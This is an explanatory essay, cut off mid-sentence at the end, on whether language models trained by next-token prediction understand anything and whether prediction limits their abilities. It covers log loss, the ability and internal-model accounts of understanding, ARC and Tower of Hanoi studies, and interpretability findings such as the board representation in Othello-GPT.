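# What it would mean for a machine to understand, and whether training on prediction limits what language models can do

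## How a language model learns by prediction, and the two questions this raises

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Engineers build the models from artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. They tune the weights on enormous collections of existing writing until the program predicts that writing well. Around 1950, long before these models existed, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text to measure how predictable the language is. Engineers now train language models to do essentially the same task, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek note in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

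Programs that started from this game now hold conversations, write software and solve hard problems in mathematics. Their success has reopened an argument that goes back at least to Descartes, who thought that someone might build a machine that utters words, but never one that could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The two questions now are whether a system that learned by prediction understands anything, and whether learning that way limits what it can come to do. Both depend on what the training involves.

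### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces do not always match the meaningful parts of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, which average 4.79 characters each on ordinary web text.

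Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" as if the vocabulary had only four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, even a whole essay, the program repeatedly draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. If the first draw gives "all", the network then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

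The person running the model can change how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. Dividing every score by a "temperature" of 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. A temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves the four words almost equally likely. Always taking the top token produces generic, repetitive prose. Drawing from the unaltered probabilities can produce incoherent prose, because the thousands of odd tokens in the tail are each unlikely but together turn up often enough to spoil sentences. The same network can therefore produce dull, sensible or incoherent text depending on a setting outside it, so a transcript offered as proof of what a model does or doesn't understand also reflects that setting.

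### The penalty that training lowers

During training, the right answer at each position is the token that actually comes next in the text. The training program looks up the probability the model gave that token and calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and one in a thousand gives about 10. The average penalty is the log loss, which engineers usually call "cross-entropy loss". A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

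A model can learn a lot from predicting words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can't reliably predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" without learning some arithmetic and literary history. It can also learn biases, such as continuing "The professor said that" with "he".

How low can the log loss go? Write p for the true probability of each possible next token and q for the probability the model gives it. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the loss in two:

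−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The left side is the log loss. The term −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the text, which doesn't contain q, so changing the model doesn't affect it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the same identity for whole documents, where the number of tokens times the average loss equals the entropy of the documents plus the KL divergence.

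Suppose that in some body of text, "green" follows "the light turned" 80% of the time and "red" follows it 20% of the time. An untrained model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit whichever word comes next. A perfect predictor would give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss would be 0.32 bits on each "green" and 2.32 bits on each "red", which averages to 0.72 bits. That average is the entropy, and the other 0.28 bits of the untrained model's loss are the KL divergence. An overconfident model that gave "green" a probability of 0.99 would do worse than the untrained one, with an average loss of about 1.34 bits, because its loss on each "red" would be more than 6 bits.

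The gap also affects how well a model can compress text. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor, and a worse predictor makes longer files, by almost exactly the amount of its excess loss. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that the average length of a compressed document is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits.

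Nobody knows p for real text, so the entropy has to be estimated. Shannon estimated about 1 bit per letter for English, compared with a maximum of 4.8 bits for 27 characters (the alphabet and the space). According to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), language models have since confirmed his figure. Any model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text this bound falls slowly as the model is given more of the preceding text, with no sign of levelling off up to about 10,000 characters. The entropy of the next character therefore depends on how much text precedes it.

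*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also splits the loss into a fixed floor and a part that shrinks as the model and its training data grow, and derives that scaling either the model or the data far beyond the other brings no benefit. Current models are already close to the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models and estimates the floor at about 0.593 bits per byte for text with 512 bytes of context. Under the same conditions, the best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a loss of 0.638.

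Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in ability, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how much a model could still learn from prediction. The loss is an average over all the text, including every comma and every "the". If a model's loss were 10 bits higher on one byte in ten thousand, say at the decisive step of each argument, its average would rise by just 0.001 bits per byte.

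### Base models and further training

Prediction training alone produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. The products people use have had further training. In instruction tuning, engineers keep the log loss but train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people mark which of two responses is better, and engineers use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the better kind more likely. Developers also train "reasoning" models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering.

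Instruction tuning still trains a model to predict the next token, but on different data. The objective changes only when training uses rewards. Claims about "the limits of prediction" can therefore mean several things, and a claim that is true of base models may be false of commercial systems.

### Why the two questions can have different answers

On one view, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it reliably. A limit on ability is then also a limit on understanding, and the two questions are nearly the same. On other views, understanding and ability can each exist without the other. A person who understands multiplication still can't multiply two forty-digit numbers in their head. And in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges and returning the string that matches.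 Block argued that this machine has no intelligence, even though nothing limits its performance in the conversations its database covers.

Real language models differ from Block's machine. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. A subtler worry is that a model may do well only on problems close to familiar examples, and fail when a problem changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

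Millière and Buckner also use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that, because engineers train models to minimise prediction error, the models only predict tokens and so can't reason. This argument ignores further training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of how the system works. Rejecting it leaves open whether models reason or understand, so someone has to examine the trained model to find out.

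### Four places a ceiling could come from

A ceiling is a level of ability that a method cannot pass, however far anyone scales it. A model's failure at a task today does not show that its method has a ceiling. People who claim there is one may attribute it to the objective, the data, the training process or the computation.

A model with zero KL divergence continues any text exactly as the people who write such texts would, in the same proportions and with the same mistakes. If 30% of the documents that pose some question go on to answer it wrongly, the ideal predictor gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 0.3. The training objective therefore rewards faithful imitation, and it rewards truth only to the extent that writers tell the truth. Researchers disagree about whether imitating everyone at once limits a model to human-level ability. The entropy of the text sets a minimum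 loss, but it doesn't limit ability. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of one half has reached the minimum loss for a fair coin, because nothing more about the next toss can be predicted. Predicting one token at a time doesn't rule out any ability in principle either. Cao and Vempala show that, ignoring limits on computation, predicting the next token well and modelling whole documents well are the same task.

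The training data may lack something the model needs. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a psychological test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", reads the label and expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still tended to predict that the character would expect chocolate. A later study traced many such errors to a missing fact, that people can see into transparent bags, and many of the errors disappeared once the researchers stated it. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a model trained only on language makes this mistake because it has never seen such a bag. This is weak evidence about current models, since GPT-3.5 is old and many of today's strongest systems also process images, but it clearly illustrates what a data ceiling would be.

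The training process may also be at fault, because gradient descent may fail to find the right weights even when they exist and the text contains everything needed to identify them. One possible cause is teacher forcing, the practice of always giving the model the correct preceding text during training. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, where an early mistake can lead to more. Cao and Vempala cite studies that found errors building up this way in arithmetic, path-finding and story-writing. They prove that a network that minimises the loss for its size will generate good long stretches of text, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces such a network.

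That leaves computation. Cao and Vempala give the example "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Anyone can mass-produce true sentences of this form by picking some primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. A model that works from left to right reads the product first and has to find the primes, which computer scientists generally assume is intractable when the number is the product of two large random primes. As Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, the rule of probability that splits any text into next-token steps doesn't limit how much computation each step takes.

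The source of a limit matters because different limits have different remedies. Adding pictures or laboratory results to the training data might overcome a limit that comes from the data, but it would not help with factoring. Giving the model tools or room to write out intermediate steps might ease a limit on computation. Reinforcement learning replaces the prediction objective, though researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or draws out ones the base model already had.

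### Asking whether S understands T

The question about understanding needs the same kind of sorting. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a framework in *Machine understanding*, a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist. They treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T, and ask anyone making a claim about understanding to specify both. "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither very well. T might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system could understand one without the other. They distinguish four levels for S.

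| Level | What S is | Example | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A type of method or architecture, before training | Do large language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained system | One finished model with fixed weights | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained system with access to tools, the internet or human prompting | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it through the steps? | Do graduates understand first-order logic when they have pencil and paper? |
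| Distributed system | The trained system and its resources as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

What engineers call a base model counts as a trained system in this scheme, which can be confusing. The boundaries between levels also aren't always clear in practice, since some products that look like a single model send each query to one of several. Still, the levels are useful for both questions. For example, a proof that a certain network can't solve a problem in one step applies only to the network by itself, and may not hold if the same network can use a calculator or write out its working.

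Chen and colleagues then separate what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence for it. A law student's high score on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding, largely because in people such scores go along with relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 has scored in the top 10%, which would settle whether it understands law if a high score constituted legal understanding. But if the score is only evidence, its weight depends on whether high scores go along with the same things in a machine, and nobody can assume that they do.

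Their main example makes the choice as bare as possible. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of actual observations, a finite list of times with the distance fallen in each, and returns the entry. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air friction, so on times that are in the table it can be less accurate than the recorded falls. On one and the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. (Chen and colleagues made the numbers up for the purpose.)

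Two imaginary scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, interpret these results differently. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode holds that the scores are indirect evidence at best, and concludes that EQUATION understands more deeply because its inner workings capture something of the process that produced the data, namely how distance depends on time. The table contains that relationship only implicitly, if at all. The two scientists agree on every fact about both systems, so repeating the test would not settle their disagreement, which is about what understanding is. If understanding depends on inner structure, EQUATION understands more deeply. If it depends on ability, the answer could be either system, depending on whether the test includes times missing from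 the table. If it also requires the right causal history, the answer depends on where the table and the formula came from. If it also requires conscious experience, there is no ready answer.

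## Understanding as the ability to get things right

On the ability account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it reliably. A system's internal workings matter only because of what they let it do. People mostly judge one another's understanding this way. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands fractions sets some problems.

Chen and colleagues trace this account back to the mathematician Alan Turing and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing was asking about intelligence, but the same reasoning applies to understanding. If the machine's answers are as good as the person's, it is hard to justify crediting only the person with understanding. Millière and Buckner note that language models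 can already pass short, controlled versions of the game. Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use, which suggests that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. He denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

The philosopher James Woodward offers a more specific criterion, that someone who understands a system can answer the question "what if things had been different?" For example, a child who understands a seesaw can say what will happen if the heavier rider moves towards the middle. Woodward tells the examiner which questions to ask, while Turing's questioner may ask anything and might never ask the revealing question.

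Chen and colleagues also give an example that favors the account. Suppose a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say the student understands the law, however good the encoding is.

On this account, a high score on one fixed test doesn't amount to understanding, because a student could get it by memorizing the answer key. The score is a sample of an ability that extends to new cases. The equation for falling objects can therefore be ranked above the look-up table without examining how either one works, because the table has no answer for a time that nobody recorded. It is harder to decide how far the ability extends. A system that predicts falls in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only falling objects in a vacuum. More tests narrow the answer down, but no finite number of them settles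 it.

### Block's machine and the replies to it

The standard objection to defining understanding as the ability to get things right is Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations. If the table covered every sensible conversation of up to an hour, the machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block argued that the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers who filled the table. If he is right, understanding depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on whether they are good.

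One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. At Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per letter, there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible English texts of n characters. For 300 characters, or about three sentences, that is about 10⁹⁰ texts, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real device that does well in open conversation must therefore work out its answers in some other way. This is a good defense of testing in practice, but it doesn't answer Block's objection, which requires only that the machine be conceivable, because if understanding is simply the ability to get things right, any conceivable machine with that ability understands, whatever its size.

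The other reply is that the machine lacks the ability, because its table covers only one hour and it has no response after that. Block's defenders can extend the table to a human lifetime, but then the dispute is whether a finite table differs in principle from a finite person, and neither side is the obvious winner. Both sides can still agree that failure outside the stored cases is a defect in a real system, so the practical question is how to find cases that a model hasn't stored.

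### New problems, altered problems and altered worlds

The simplest method is to test a model on problems written after its training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 papers, but the models did worse, probably because some of the 2024 problems, or close copies, were in their training data.

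A tester can also alter a familiar problem in a way that shouldn't matter. One letter-string analogy problem is to work out what "ijk" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd". A 2023 study found that GPT-3 did as well as people on such problems. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes later studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 made mistakes on variations that didn't trouble people.

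Woodward's criterion calls for changes that should matter. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models in three imaginary worlds with different laws of motion. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as the pushing stops. Another follows Aristotle's physics. Each model had five trials in each world. Together they passed 6 of 15 in each of these two worlds and none of 15 in the third, which was meant to be the hardest. In the first world, Gemini failed four of its five trials because it reverted to the real law, force equals mass times acceleration. We would expect this mistake from a system that knows the physics it has read about and can't set it aside. In its three failures there, GPT inferred the law correctly but wrote a disorganized set of rules, which is weak evidence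 that it can't answer what-if questions. Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the three models.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Another test compares what a model can explain with what it can do. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to identify the people who understand.

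Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model may interpret a concept in a way no human would, and it can then match f* on the whole keystone and still differ elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked whether the word rhymes, answers that it doesn't.

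For the main experiment they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the error rate on the classification task so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 28% of those answers wrong. They also asked models to judge their own examples. On a similar scale, where 0 is full consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

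The argument depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept can use it. Teachers may doubt this, since students often recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and also required some correct classifications, but the models did only modestly better on later tasks. They looked at examples of the models' mistakes and judged that people wouldn't make them, but didn't give people the same test.

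The models in that study are now old, but similar gaps still turn up. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character knows with how well they use it to predict or judge the character's behavior. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points, and a Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model was better at applying mental states than at recognizing them. The researchers closed part of the gap by changing how they ran the models, so the models had at least some of the ability that the plain question hadn't brought out.

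### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model may also give the right answer for a reason that won't carry over to the next case. Much of the work on this uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles of this kind, built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". People got 91% of them right and GPT-4 got 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

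That gap had closed by 2025, when Beger and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, with access to programming tools, solved 75.6% of the tasks, against 73% for people on their first attempt. They also asked for the rule in words and classified the rules by hand. In one task the intended rule was to output the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the colors that occur least often, sorting them by their code numbers and taking the second smallest. That rule fits every example and gives the right answer, but it would fail if someone renumbered the colors. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or plainly wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

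The comparison with people is rough. The models read the grids as numbers, which encourages them to form rules about numbers, while the people saw pictures. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. Scores can also understate how well a model grasped the rules. When o3 worked from images, it solved only 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40%, so it often found the rule but failed to apply it.

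On the ability account, an odd rule counts against a model only if it leads to mistakes on new cases, which can be checked by trying each rule on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each and tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, though no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the tasks. If a model's correct answers were 63% of the grids, spread at random, it would get all ten right on about 1% of tasks, so the best models seem to have grasped some rules properly and others only in part. Models are also improving quickly. Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, got 10.5% of the grids right.

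The test that comes closest to what the ability account asks for combines both lines of work. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, took the 400 public training puzzles from ARC and asked models to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five before-and-after pairs obey it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

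GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. These three models and two Chinese models each passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass several tests at once. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. The models did better than this kind of multiplication predicts. The study also found that when a model had written a correct program and then made a mistake on one of the other tests, the mistaken answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The figure shows that most of these mistakes don't come from a misstated rule, but it doesn't show how often models make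 them.

The team also took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and drew ten fresh versions of the tests for each. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20. This result is more telling because the ability account defines understanding as getting things right reliably, and the fresh tests measure reliability directly. The result is weaker as evidence against 2026 models in general, because the team mostly ran them at low reasoning effort to save money, and because no group of people took the five tests, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

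### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about altered problems concerns making them harder. Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

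The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones, at about eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack reasoning that generalizes.

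The most damaging reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so the Apple team had been marking models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long lists of moves short, and that they solved a 15-disk tower with high accuracy when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen admits that the program test was small.

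Lawsen's other point was statistical, and it matters for any long task. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability. Its chance of a perfect list then falls off a cliff, with no change in how well it grasps the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
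| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended the rest. Models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, they made their first mistake after roughly 40 to 50 moves, far short of any output limit. A constant chance of error on each move could explain that, but it doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

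Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran an independent replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, whose results partly supported both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time to avoid long outputs, and the model still failed from around eight disks. But solving eight disks requires 255 correct moves, so this result doesn't rule out a small, constant chance of error on each move as the cause.

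Newer models can solve harder versions of some puzzles, but they still fail beyond a certain point. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of the Apple team's puzzle types, and that their chains of thought keep growing in step with the length of the plan. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, still reports a sharp collapse in performance as the puzzles require more moves.

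Writing out all 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is a test of care. Many people who understand the puzzle perfectly well would fail, though Shojaee and colleagues give no human score for comparison. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is better evidence of understanding the method, but they object that this program is standard and probably in the training data. A version of the puzzle with a changed rule, whose solution isn't in any textbook, would be a better test than either.

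### What a rising exam score establishes

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions across many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". The independent tester Artificial Analysis had also measured a high score in October 2026, 68% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a refined 1,000-question version of the exam.

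The rise shows that the low scores of early 2025 did not mark a ceiling, and anyone who took them as evidence that language models can't answer expert questions was wrong. It is weaker evidence of understanding in any one subject. The 2026 score measures a model together with its tools, which may be a search engine or a calculator. The exam has also been a prominent target for almost two years, and a measure tends to get worse when developers aim at it. Leaked answers can't fully explain what these systems do, since AI also produced new mathematical proofs in 2026, but the score doesn't show how much of it comes from familiarity. Woodward would also want to know whether a model that gets a question right would still get it right with one assumption changed, and a single score doesn't show that either.

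### The result that would decide it

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a co-author of both of Beger's studies, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure AI, which she regards as a kind of "alien intelligence." She offers six principles for better tests and borrows from psychologists who study babies and animals, whose subjects can't explain themselves either. She gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. More sums of the same kind would never have revealed the mistake, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions and found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been reacting to tiny movements that questioners made without noticing.

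*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that assessment should go beyond behavior, since researchers can inspect a model's internal workings in ways that no examiner can inspect a student's. On a strict ability account, these findings are only evidence of how the model will behave.

A decisive test on this account would examine one system, with fixed settings and tools, on one concept. It would use problems written after training, vary them in ways that should and shouldn't change the answer, and repeatedly ask for several uses of the concept. People who understand the concept would take the same test in the same format. If the system matched them throughout, it would understand the concept, whatever was going on inside it. It would not understand the concept if it fell well short and neither more thinking time nor a different format closed the gap. PotARCin is the closest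 test so far, and the scores of 1–8% on new puzzles count against the models tested. Equally bad scores from the same models at full reasoning effort would refute the claim that they understand the concepts, provided ordinary people passed.

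## Understanding as having the right model inside

On the internal-model account, a system understands something if its inner states mirror that thing's structure and guide what the system does. Good answers are only evidence of those states. Philosophers often describe human understanding as knowledge of how one thing depends on another. Knowledge normally involves belief, and people disagree about whether AI systems believe anything, so Chen and colleagues suggest that an account of machine understanding could require inner states with the same sort of content, whether or not they are beliefs.

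Computer scientists call such inner states a world model. The states must preserve some of the structure of what they represent, and the system must use them. A railway map, for example, preserves which stations are neighbors even if it distorts the distances, but it helps only travelers who look at it. World models can differ in depth. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of planetary orbits, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

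The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld explains the value of structure in terms of compression. Roughly, someone understands a thing better when they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. By this measure, the equation for falling objects is better than the look-up table because one line replaces an endless list of entries. The word "useful" matters because a zip file of a physics textbook is also small and accurate, but unzipping it only gives back the textbook. Chen and colleagues class Wilkenfeld's view as a hybrid because it requires both an ability and a representation.

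The view seems to fit language models well, because a model with a lower log loss compresses text better. But researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it also contains a compact version of what the text is about.

### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort what researchers have found there into three tiers.

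| Tier | What the network has inside | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | One inner state for the many ways in which a thing can appear | A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Links between such states that match the facts, including facts that change | A game board inside a network called Othello-GPT |
| Principled understanding | A rule that generates the facts | A network that learned to add on a circle |

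The bridge finding comes from researchers at Anthropic. At each layer, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers, and a "feature" is a direction in the space of such lists. A model has more features than there are numbers in the list, so the directions overlap. To separate them, the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a much longer one that is mostly zeros. They checked which inputs made each entry nonzero. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses came only when the input included the bridge. When they fixed this entry at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

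Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature helps to produce the output rather than merely accompanying it. That seems right, but the test is crude. No ordinary text would put the network in such a state, and strongly amplifying anything in it connected with bridges might have a similar effect. Researchers still dispute how far the features that sparse autoencoders find are the model's own. In a more precise test, researchers would change one fact inside a network and predict exactly which outputs should change.

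### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disk so that a line of the opponent's disks is trapped between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped disks change color. One move can flip disks in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens such as "E3", one for each disk placed. The training data didn't include the board, the rules, or the fact that D3 is next to E3. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because the team trained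 another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, which are small, separately trained classifiers. After each move, each of the network's eight layers holds 512 numbers. The team recorded these numbers during many games, along with the true board position, and trained a probe to predict from the 512 numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. On positions held back from training, the best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. This comparison is essential because the probe itself learns, so it could have been working out the board from traces of the move list. In that case, it should have done well on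 the untrained network too.

A probe shows that information is present, but the network might never use it, so the team tested whether changing the information changed the network's predictions. For a square with a white disk, for example, they adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe read the disk as black. They had to repeat the adjustment in the later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original disk from the earlier moves. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves left out and illegal ones included, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), where the network could not have succeeded by matching games against familiar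 sequences.

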